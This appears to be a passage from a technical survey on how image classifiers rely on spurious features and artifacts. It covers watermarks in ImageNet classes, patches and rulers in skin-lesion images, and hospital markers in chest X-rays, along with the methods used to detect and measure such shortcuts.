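In each of 26 further classes, the same audit found at least one relevant neuron that matched no valid feature. For example, the network used snow as evidence for "shovel" and a child as evidence for "screwdriver". This suggests that spurious features are common, but the audit is a poor way to count them because the result depends on how complete the list of valid features is. If the list omits "hooves", a neuron that detects hooves can be mistaken for a fault in the network.

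Matching neurons to descriptions can also miss much of a model's dependence on artifacts. In an experiment on skin lesions, Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of a layer's 512 neurons because they matched artifacts such as rulers, band-aids and red skin. Adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy by more than 20%, so the remaining neurons evidently carried information about the colour even though they had not matched an artifact. Retraining with artificial artifacts greatly reduced the sensitivity to the tint.

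Sparse autoencoders can provide cleaner concepts than individual neurons. *BlueGlass* (2025) applies one to the object detector Grounding DINO and shows the 64 examples that most activate each feature. One feature responded to hands, and in some of its examples the detector predicted a knife or mobile phone that was absent or hard to make out. The autoencoder isolated the feature, but someone still had to interpret the examples to recognise it as a possible shortcut.

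Chen, Li and Peng's study of concept circuits goes further by giving a numerical rule for calling a concept spurious. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), they train a sparse model to imitate part of a vision transformer's computation. They then measure how strongly an earlier feature s affects a later feature t:

w_s→t = (Σ_l d_s,l) · e_t

ŵ_s→t = P(s and t are both active) · w_s→t

The vector d_s,l describes what s adds to layer l, and e_t describes what activates t. The sum covers the layers between s and t. The second formula reduces the weight of connections between features that rarely occur together.

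To test whether these weights matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important earlier features for each of 50 ImageNet classes with their average activations. The mean accuracy of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet fell from 70% to 44%, while replacing random features lowered it only to 66%. This is good evidence that the circuits identify features the network uses.

Their rule classifies a feature as spurious if the network relies on it heavily but it rarely accompanies the class. They measure reliance by the strength of the feature's connection to a late-layer feature that strongly supports the class, and frequency in images of the class from three labelled datasets, ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome. The rule identified graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both match earlier findings from neural PCA, but two classes with known answers are too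 few to show how often the rule would wrongly flag a feature or miss an artifact.

The rule also classifies features by how rare they are, not by whether they belong to the class. If a network relies on the hockey players in photographs of "puck", the rule would classify the players as "causal" because they are common. It could also classify a real part of an object as spurious because that part is seldom visible.

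The reference images matter too. If graffiti appears in 30% of 1,300 ImageNet photographs of freight cars and 5% of 300 photographs from elsewhere, it appears in about 25% of the combined collection, so most of ImageNet's bias remains. Excluding ImageNet from the reference data would give a more independent standard, although another dataset may have its own biases.

The reweighting can also rank a strong but rare artifact below a weaker, more common feature. For example, a feature with a raw weight of 5 that is active together with the target 10% of the time gets a final weight of 0.5, while a feature with a raw weight of 1 that is active with the target 60% of the time gets 0.6.

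Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could remove a known shortcut in Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. After they switched off features found only in the circuits for one background, accuracy on waterbirds against land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds against land fell from 98% to 95%. The program selected the features automatically but needed training images already sorted by background. Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for producing such groups, apart from sorting the images by hand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting the concepts requires human inspection.

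Language models can suggest names for features that nobody has listed. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses one model to describe each image and another to extract objects, attributes and settings from the descriptions. It merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television", then looks for associations between these items and a vision-language model's answers. This requires no fixed list of candidate features, but an association alone does not make a feature illegitimate, since a model should associate sails with sailing boats. The search also covers only what the descriptions mention, and a captioning model might mention a brick wall but leave out a faint watermark.

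## Measuring sensitivity to watermarks class by class

Someone who suspects that a watermark affects a network's predictions can test this directly by adding the text to a photograph and checking how the score for each class changes. Adding text is easy, and the network rescores every class at once, which is probably why researchers have measured the effects of watermarks more thoroughly than those of other artifacts.

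### The carton watermark

The best-known case is the ImageNet class "carton", where many training photographs have Chinese characters across the centre. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2023) reports that the characters name a carton factory or a contact person there. The smaller mark at the bottom right of carton photographs is weaker evidence for "carton" because it also appears in many other classes.

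None of the 50 validation images of cartons has the Chinese characters, so a network that relies on them loses accuracy there. The horse tag, by contrast, raised test scores because the test images had it too. ResNet-50 classifies 48% of the carton images correctly, compared with 76% of images overall.

The complete absence is surprising, because ImageNet's organisers gathered both sets in the same way. If a tenth of the carton photographs they collected had the characters, only about 1 in 200 random samples of 50 would have none. The selection probably differed between the two sets at some step. No one would have found the watermark from the low score alone, since cartons could be hard to recognise.

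### Four scripts and a thousand outputs

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested which other classes are sensitive to such text. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and removed two that already had Chinese watermarks. They made four watermarked copies of each remaining photograph, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. Each watermark was a random string of seven symbols in a random position. The Chinese, Latin and Hindi symbols came from the 20 most common in each script.

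They ran all the images through 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet. For each class output, they calculated an AUC, A, for how well its score separates the watermarked images from the originals. An output whose score rises reliably when text is present has an AUC near 1, and one whose score falls reliably has an AUC near 0. To treat both directions alike, they also used

d = max(A, 1 − A)

so an AUC of 0.1 gives the same d, 0.9, as an AUC of 0.9.

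Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. Besides "carton", they raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has much to do with writing. "Safe" is also the class in which Achtibat and colleagues traced a watermark through a network's channels. In GoogLeNet, an early deep network, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to Chinese characters. That number depends on how large d must be for an output to count as sensitive, but nearly all of the 20 networks had some sensitive outputs.

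Latin letters and digits gave lower AUCs, and the most sensitive classes included "web site" and "book jacket". Websites and book covers normally contain text, so letters are legitimate evidence for these classes. The same AUC would therefore be a sign of Clever Hans behaviour for "broom" but not for "book jacket".

Some outputs instead had lower scores when Chinese characters were present. A plausible reason is that training rewards a network for lowering the scores of all the wrong classes. If a watermarked photograph usually shows a carton, the network can use the watermark as evidence against classes it might otherwise confuse with cartons. It is less plausible that the scores fell because the text covered part of each picture, since the other scripts did too and had no comparable effect.

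The sensitivity can carry over to new tasks. Bykov and colleagues took DenseNet-161, kept its internal features fixed, and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a different collection of photographs. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to Chinese characters made the new outputs much less sensitive to them. They could leave out up to 10% of the features without a significant loss of accuracy.

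### Why the AUC is not a share of predictions

A watermark can reliably shift a class's score without ever changing a prediction. Suppose the "broom" scores of ordinary photographs are normally distributed around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a watermark adds 2 to each of them. The AUC for separating watermarked from ordinary photographs by this score is then 0.92. But if the winning class usually scores about 12, the model will still almost never predict "broom".

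Conversely, if a watermark pushes the "broom" score above all others in 5% of photographs and has no effect on the rest, the AUC is only about 0.53, even though 5% of predictions change.

Two features of the probe make the count of 285 harder to interpret. It uses class scores instead of probabilities, so a watermark that raised all 1,000 scores by the same amount would change every AUC but no probability. It also compares random pairs of images, so differences between photographs can hide a small score increase that occurs in every photograph. Comparing each photograph with its own watermarked copy would reveal the increase.

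The share of real predictions that depend on a watermark also depends on how common the watermark is. If 2% of broom photographs had Chinese characters and the network would misclassify a tenth of those photographs with the characters removed, 0.2% of the predictions for broom photographs would depend on the watermark. The probe doesn't measure how common the watermark is or how often removing it would cause an error, because the researchers put a watermark on every copy and hardly any of the photographs show the class in question.

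### ImageNet-W

Li and colleagues counted changed predictions instead. Their test set, ImageNet-W, consists of ImageNet's validation images with a half-transparent white watermark across the centre. It repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, so it imitates the look of the carton watermark but not its meaning. They measured how much accuracy changes over all classes and how much it changes on the carton images alone. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

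| Network | Training data | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14, first trained to fill in missing patches | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| ViT-H/14, pretrained on more data | 3.6 billion images, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million captioned web images | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
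| Average of 19 networks | – | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

ResNet-50 recognises 44 of the 50 cartons with the watermark and 24 without it. CLIP recognises only six more with the watermark, but this gain is notable because CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, the web collection used to train CLIP, so the correlation also exists outside ImageNet.

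The carton images are better evidence of sensitivity to the carton watermark than accuracy over all classes, which text can also reduce by covering part of the object or raising the scores of classes other than "carton". For CLIP, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.03 percentage points, which can explain almost none of the 4.9-point loss in accuracy. For ResNet-50, it rose by 7.6 points, so "carton" accounts for much of the loss but probably not all of it.

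Li and colleagues also tried other texts on ResNet-50:

| Text | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters for the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Korean word for "shortcut", twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Japanese word for "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English word "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| The letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic word for "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

They conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content. Its meaning doesn't matter, but its appearance clearly matters a lot. Korean script raises accuracy on the carton class almost as much as the original watermark does, while with twelve Latin letters the model classifies only two more images correctly. ResNet-50 seems to have learned to detect dense blocks of short strokes, which also explains why Latin letters and digits had little effect on classes like "broom" in the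 four-script probe.

### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Earlier experiments showed that retraining can weaken a network's reliance on watermarks, but networks often use several spurious features at once. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on images altered to target one feature at a time. They measured reliance on the background as the accuracy lost when an object moves from a background typical of its class to a random one.

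| Change to the training images | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25.4 | +30 | −5.2 |
| Random watermarks added | −5.8 | +14 | −5.3 |
| Backgrounds replaced | −25.0 | +36 | −4.7 |
| Textures repainted | −25.9 | +36 | −5.7 |

Replacing the background reduced reliance on it but increased the effect of the watermark on cartons, probably because the watermark's characters lie across the carton itself and remain when the background changes. Repainting the textures also leaves the characters visible, and sometimes makes them clearer.

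This is weak evidence by itself, since the increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to only three images, and the effect over all classes hardly changed. A more convincing result comes from UrbanCars, an artificial dataset that Li and colleagues built to study the problem. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches in 95%.

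An ordinarily trained network lost 15.4 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading. The loss rose to 60.2 points when the training set was balanced so that the object no longer predicted the type of car. Some of this increase may come from discarding about nine tenths of the images to balance the set. But a method that keeps all the images and gives more weight to the groups with the most errors also doubled the loss, to 31.4 points. The network evidently relied more on the background when it could no longer rely on the object.

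*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports the same effect with a watermark. The experiment placed birds on land or water backgrounds and added a stock-photo watermark. Both the background and the watermark were correlated with the type of bird. Training against the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training against the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Both drops, averaged over five training runs, are much larger than their margins of error.

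Li and colleagues had some success in suppressing several features at once. They trained a separate last layer for each type of change and a small classifier that weights the layers for each image. The carton effect fell from 30 to 10 points and the loss on random backgrounds from 5.2 to 3.8, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. The method works only for features that have already been identified.

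### The Granny Smith watermark

A watermark can also affect a class in which it is rare. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, discovered an example by generating counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for a network to assign it to a different class. Starting from a photograph x₀, they looked for the image x that solves

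maximise log p_k(x), subject to (Σ |x_i − x₀,i|^1.5)^(1/1.5) ≤ ε

where p_k is the probability of the target class k, the sum runs over all pixel values, and ε limits the total change. The exponent affects where the changes appear. With an exponent of 2 they spread over the whole picture, and with 1 they turn a few pixels into extreme colours. An exponent of 1.5 keeps most changes on the object. Like neural PCA, the method needs an adversarially robust network.

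When the target class was "Granny Smith", a green apple, the generated images repeatedly contained something like text. Boreiko and colleagues then checked the class's 1,300 training images and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto. They had generated the images from photographs of other things, such as a bell pepper, so they found the problem without first seeing a watermarked apple. An attribution map could have shown the problem only on an image with the watermark.

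To test the suspicion, they added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to all their test images. Precision is the share of "Granny Smith" predictions that are correct:

| Network | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, "Granny Smith" |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% |

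The large drop in precision comes from very few images. The published percentages are consistent with a test set containing 30 Granny Smiths, in which ResNet-50's false "Granny Smith" predictions rose from 3 to 22. If every class had 30 test images, the watermark added 19 of these errors among about 30,000 photographs. The total loss of accuracy corresponds to about 4,100 images, so nearly all of it comes from images misclassified as other classes. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the watermark contains lines typical of other classes, such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel".

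This EfficientNet-B7 was trained on both ImageNet's labels and JFT-300M, a private collection of 300 million images. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that JFT-300M contains the same artifact. That is possible, but ImageNet's labels alone could explain the result.

### Reading the text or recognising the watermark

Newer networks can be misled by text in another way, because many of them learn from images paired with captions and can partly read. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, compared CLIP and SigLIP, which both learn from captioned images, with DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They left these networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each to distinguish ten ImageNet classes. They then wrote the name of a wrong class across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell, in percentage points:

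| Test images | Text | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | "husky" | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Goldfish | "church" | 24 | 12 | 0 |

Each class has 50 test images, so the word "husky" made CLIP misclassify 21 more cat images. The researchers selected these pairs because they lowered accuracy the most, so the average effect of a wrong word is smaller. They suggest that DINOv2 is unaffected because it never learned to connect images with text.

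The experiment measures more than the ability to read, because Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained the classifiers on copies of the images with the correct class name written across them, to make them more sensitive. A classifier could learn to associate a certain pattern of letters with huskies without understanding the word. DINOv2's classifier was trained the same way and still lost no accuracy, which suggests that its features contain little usable information about which word is present.

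The main purpose of SwordBench is to compare ways of removing a concept from a network's features. It measures the share of the lost accuracy that remains after the correction:

SD = (clean accuracy − corrected accuracy) / (clean accuracy − watermarked accuracy)

An SD of 0 means complete recovery, and an SD of 1 means no improvement. For SigLIP and goldfish labelled "church", a linear classifier was among the best methods at detecting the watermark, but removing its direction left an SD of 0.69. A method based on the differences between each image's features with and without the text detected the watermark poorly, but removing its direction left an SD of only 0.15. The original loss was only six goldfish, so the two methods differ by about three images. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier finding that the direction that best separates two groups may not be the direction in which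 they differ.

Testing whether a model reads a watermark's text requires a different test from checking whether it has learned to associate the watermark's appearance with a class. Reading cannot explain why the Chinese word for "shortcut" makes networks recognise more cartons, since the word's meaning has nothing to do with boxes. The random strings in the four-script probe have no meaning, so a consistent reaction to them must come from their appearance. CLIP probably has both weaknesses, because wrong class names lowered its accuracy and the Chinese watermark made it recognise six more cartons.

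The original carton photographs combine the two. A network that could read Chinese might correctly infer a carton from the name of a carton factory, while ResNet-50 only needs to recognise the dense strokes. DINOv2's result does not show whether it would ignore such a watermark, since "carton" was not among the ten classes and all the text was in English. Testing this would require training a classifier on DINOv2's features with ImageNet's carton photographs, then changing the characters while keeping their style. If the network still predicted "carton" whatever the characters meant, it would be relying on the correlation.

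## How common artifacts are in ImageNet and other datasets

An estimate of how common artifacts are can measure the share of images that contain one, the share of classes in which a model uses one, or the share of predictions that would change if the artifact were removed. These shares can differ widely, as they do for the carton watermark. Chormai and colleagues labelled 100 carton photographs by hand and found the watermark on 42 of them, and many networks use it as evidence for the class. But none of the 50 validation images of cartons has the watermark, so removing it could not change any of those 50 predictions.

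Suppose a "lantern" class has 1,000 photographs, 150 of which carry a seller's logo. A network uses the logo as evidence in all 150, but it can recognise most of them from the lantern alone, so editing the logo out changes only 12 predictions. The dataset has nine other classes of the same size, and none contain artifacts.

| Measure | "Lantern" class | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the logo | 15% | 1.5% |
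| Classes in which the network uses it | 1 of 1 | 10% |
| Predictions that change without it | 1.2% | 0.12% |

It would be correct to report either that one class in ten is affected or that about one prediction in 800 depends on an artifact. The share of classes would stay at 10% whether the logo was on 15 lantern photographs or 900, as long as the network still used it. If a different network ignored the logo, the shares of affected classes and predictions would fall to zero, but the share of images with the logo would not change. None of these three measures covers errors outside the dataset, such as predicting "lantern" for a photograph of a bicycle from the same seller.

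### Counts of affected ImageNet classes

Most of the large ImageNet studies count classes, or features within classes:

| Study | What it counts | Screened per class | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | Units that respond to the background or a separate object | 5 units | Majority of 5 crowd workers | 630 of 5,000, in 357 of 1,000 classes |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Components that can produce the prediction without the object | 10 components | 1 researcher and 1 checker | 322 of 10,000, in 233 of 1,000 classes |
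| Bykov and colleagues | Class scores that respond to Chinese characters | The class score | Nobody (AUC threshold) | Up to 285 of 1,000 classes, depending on the network |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Classes with a relevant neuron that matches no valid feature | Relevant neurons | CLIP, using a written list | 26 of 26 classes |
| Anders and colleagues | Classes with a candidate for Clever Hans behaviour | The whole class, for 103 classes | The researchers | AUCs of the ranking by τ |

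The results range from 23% to 100% of classes, mainly because the studies count different things. None of the studies measures how many classes have artifacts in the narrow sense of watermarks, borders and similar marks.

The first two counts could be far too high for this purpose, because most of their entries are backgrounds or accompanying objects, and some of these are useful evidence. Singla and colleagues point out that a flame's glare can make a matchstick unrecognisable, and the flame is then a good reason to predict "matchstick", although it counts as spurious.

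The same counts could also be too low. A search of five units or ten components may miss a watermark that is small or appears on only a dozen photographs. Suppose 50 of the 357 classes on Singla and colleagues' list had an artifact. If the search had missed artifacts in 100 of the other 643 classes, the true total would be 150, and if it had missed them in 400, the total would be 450. Both totals are compatible with the published count of 357, so that count is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of classes with artifacts.

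Bykov and colleagues' count is closer to the narrow sense because it concerns writing. But it measures how networks respond to text added to images, and a network's output for a class can be sensitive to Chinese characters even if few or none of that class's images contain them.

The 63 random classes would be the best basis for an estimate, but Anders and colleagues say only that candidates there were sporadic. Even an exact count would leave a wide margin of error with so few classes. If 3 of the 63 had a candidate, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 13%, or about 10 to 130 of the 1,000 classes.

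### Counts of affected images

Researchers have counted the images with artifacts in a few classes. Boreiko and colleagues found watermarks on 90 of 1,300 Granny Smith photographs (7%), and the horse tag appears on about a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse images. Researchers examined these classes because they already suspected a problem, so the average rate across them would overstate the rate in a typical class.

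Two of the 1,000 ImageNet images that Bykov and colleagues started from in their experiment already had Chinese watermarks. If the sample is representative, about 0.2% of the 1.28 million training images have one, or roughly 2,600 images, with a 95% confidence interval from about 300 to 9,200. Cartons alone could account for some 550 of these, if the 42% rate holds for the whole class. This would fit the idea that the watermark is rare overall but concentrated in a few classes, which makes it informative to a classifier. The estimate leaves out text in other scripts, including the logos of picture agencies.

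The clustering studies mostly describe how common borders and near-duplicates are without measuring their rates. Anders and colleagues describe the repeated laptop pictures as a large cluster and say that only a few photographs of stoles have rounded corners. A program could count both kinds of flaw without a classifier by searching for bands of uniform pixels along the edges and for pairs of images that are almost identical after shrinking. This count would include artifacts that no model uses, which is appropriate for measuring the share of affected images but would overstate the share of classes with Clever Hans behaviour.

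### How many ImageNet predictions would change

SpuFix, the correction by Neuhaus and colleagues, removes the support of all 322 harmful components at once, so its effect on accuracy gives some idea of how many predictions depend on known spurious features. It lowered the accuracy of their robust ResNet-50 by 0.6 points, a net loss of about 300 correct answers on 50,000 validation images. Some of the losses were in classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where cropping often removes the object and leaves only the surroundings as evidence. Two much more accurate networks, ConvNeXt-L and VOLO-D5, stayed at 84.8% and 87.1%.

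These small changes in accuracy probably understate how much the networks depend on artifacts, because gains offset losses. A network that no longer treats a feeder as evidence for "hummingbird" can miss a hummingbird it had classified correctly, while one that no longer treats a water jet as evidence for "fireboat" can correctly classify a fountain it had mistaken for a fireboat. If each happened 100 times, 200 predictions would change but accuracy would stay the same. SpuFix also removes only part of the dependence, since the AUCs of most of the stronger networks barely improved.

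Although harmful spurious features exist in hundreds of classes, the results suggest that they determine few of accurate networks' predictions on validation images. The risk is greater for images from other sources.

### Coloured patches and rulers in skin images

In medical datasets, a single artifact can affect a much larger share of a class. ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 images of skin lesions, taken through a skin microscope and sorted into nine diagnoses. Many images of naevi (harmless moles) show a large coloured patch beside the mole. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to one study of naevi in children. Like the horse tag, they indicate where an image came from. The patches became associated with one diagnosis because the archive combines images from independent research groups, and one group used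 them when photographing naevi.

Anders and colleagues call the patches band-aids, while Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, studied them as colour calibration charts. Researchers did not need attribution statistics to discover the patches, and Anders and colleagues treated them as a known problem.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that half of the non-cancerous images in a common two-class version of the data have a patch. None of the cancerous images do, so a network can classify half of the harmless lesions correctly from the patch alone. The danger is that it will classify a melanoma as harmless because there is a patch next to it.

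In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), a network scored 87.5% on samples with patches and 61.5% on clean ones. The patch may not explain the whole 26-point difference. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* notes that images with patches consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

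Nauta and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the images. They trained a VGG-16 classifier on data in which only benign images had patches, then inserted patches into images without them and removed existing ones by inpainting. According to the summary in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), the classifier based its benign predictions partly on the patches, and inserting them into malignant images significantly increased misdiagnosis. According to the editorial of the journal's *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis”*, adding patches to all lesion images largely removed this shortcut.

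Rulers are a weaker cue. A rough count in *Interpretations are useful* (2019) found a ruler or other measuring tool in 13% of cancerous and 5% of benign images, and heatmaps showed that the networks had learned to use this cue. If 20% of all images were cancerous, the presence of a ruler would raise the probability of cancer to 39%. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that the correlation arises because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them.

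An artifact's cause affects how well a network that relies on it works outside the dataset. The patches came from one study, so they should be absent at other clinics. Doctors elsewhere probably also measure worrying lesions, so a network that uses rulers might stay accurate there. But its predictions would reflect the doctor's suspicion, so it would be of little use to a patient who photographs a mole at home.

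*ICON decomposition* (2026) gives correlations for the whole dataset, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Image property | Diagnosis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Red colour | Naevus | 0.22 |
| Ruler | Melanoma | 0.18 |
| Reflection | Benign keratosis | 0.16 |

Networks learned the ruler cue even though its correlation would be only about 0.13, based on the rough count and the same assumption that one image in five is cancerous. The low values here could therefore still matter. The researchers also set aside 795 images (3.1% of the dataset) with an artifact from the microscope's lens.

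### Shirt collars in face photographs

Researchers use Adience, a collection of face photographs, to test age and gender classifiers. Earlier work had used layer-wise relevance propagation to identify several biases in the dataset. Anders and colleagues examined shirt collars, which they describe as common in photographs labelled "male" and quite rare in those labelled "female". Because a collar is part of the person's clothing, it is closer to an accompanying object than to a watermark. It is still a spurious feature, and a classifier that relies on it can make stereotyped errors.

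Their VGG-16 network classified 94.02% of the test photographs correctly. To estimate the effect of collars, they selected male faces with and without collars, fitted a concept activation vector, and removed its influence at a late layer:

| Photographs labelled | Errors that became correct | Correct answers that became errors |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Female | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The network made few errors to begin with, so the correction introduced more errors than it removed, and accuracy fell. If the test set had equal numbers of men and women and the network was equally accurate for both, the correction changed about 1% of all predictions. It affected the network's confidence more widely, lowering the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.40.

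These figures probably include more than the effect of collars. The vector also responded to uncovered ears, which are common in the same photographs. Anders and colleagues had fitted it only to male faces, so it was less precise on female ones, where it wrongly responded to a pearl necklace and the outline of long hair.

### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

A cue can also be present in practically every image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital (MSH) and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care (IU). They trained one network to detect pneumonia and another to recognise the hospital system:

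| Source | X-rays | With pneumonia | Test images with source correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
| MSH | 42,396 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| IU | 3,807 | 1.0% | 95.59% |

Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but removing it would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each and found that, on average, any one of 36 regions was enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images may contribute.

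The hospital is a strong cue for pneumonia in the combined data, because about nine tenths of the X-rays with pneumonia came from MSH and about four fifths of those without it came from NIH. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the MSH images when Zech and colleagues tested them separately. Networks trained on only one hospital's images scored about the same on that hospital's test images, with 0.750 for NIH and 0.802 for MSH. Telling the two hospitals apart therefore contributed much to the high combined score. On IU images, the jointly trained network scored 0.815.

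To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five datasets with 10,000 patients from each of NIH and MSH. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at MSH | AUC on NIH and MSH | AUC on IU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
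| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more informative the hospital was, the better the network did on test images from the same hospitals, which is strong evidence that it used the hospital as a cue. Its results on IU images tended to get worse, but this decline is less certain because the IU data include only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals of the best and worst IU results overlap.

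Data from a single hospital can contain the same kind of cue. Another network identified whether portable X-rays came from MSH's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

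Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may come from how the X-rays were labeled. For MSH, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. A network that learns to recognize the hospital may therefore also be learning how its staff write reports.

### Medical benchmarks in 2026

Recent benchmarks mostly control the strength of a shortcut instead of measuring how often shortcuts occur. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in 100,014 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, with the patient's sex as the misleading cue. They also used retinal scans with an artificial cue. A network's reliance on the cue depended on how strongly the cue correlated with the diagnosis in the training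 data. A figure for the share of predictions that depend on an artifact therefore applies only to one model and one training set.

One of the corrections they tested is rebalancing, which repeats images with rare combinations of cue and diagnosis. Suppose 400 of 500 X-rays with fluid show men, and 400 of 500 without fluid show women. Using each of the 200 exceptions four times makes sex useless for predicting the diagnosis. Other corrections divide the network's internal features into a part for the diagnosis, z₁, and a part for the cue, z₂. Training then minimises

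L = L_class + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where L_class is the average classification error for the diagnosis and the cue, D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts, and λ sets how much that dependence counts. The best results came from combining this kind of separation with rebalancing.

Both approaches require each training image to be labelled for the cue. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex and the scanner used, but not whether a coloured patch lies beside a mole. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods and found that counterfactual knowledge distillation, the only one that does not need such labels, was the most consistently effective. This method generates altered images that would change the network's prediction and adds them to the training data.
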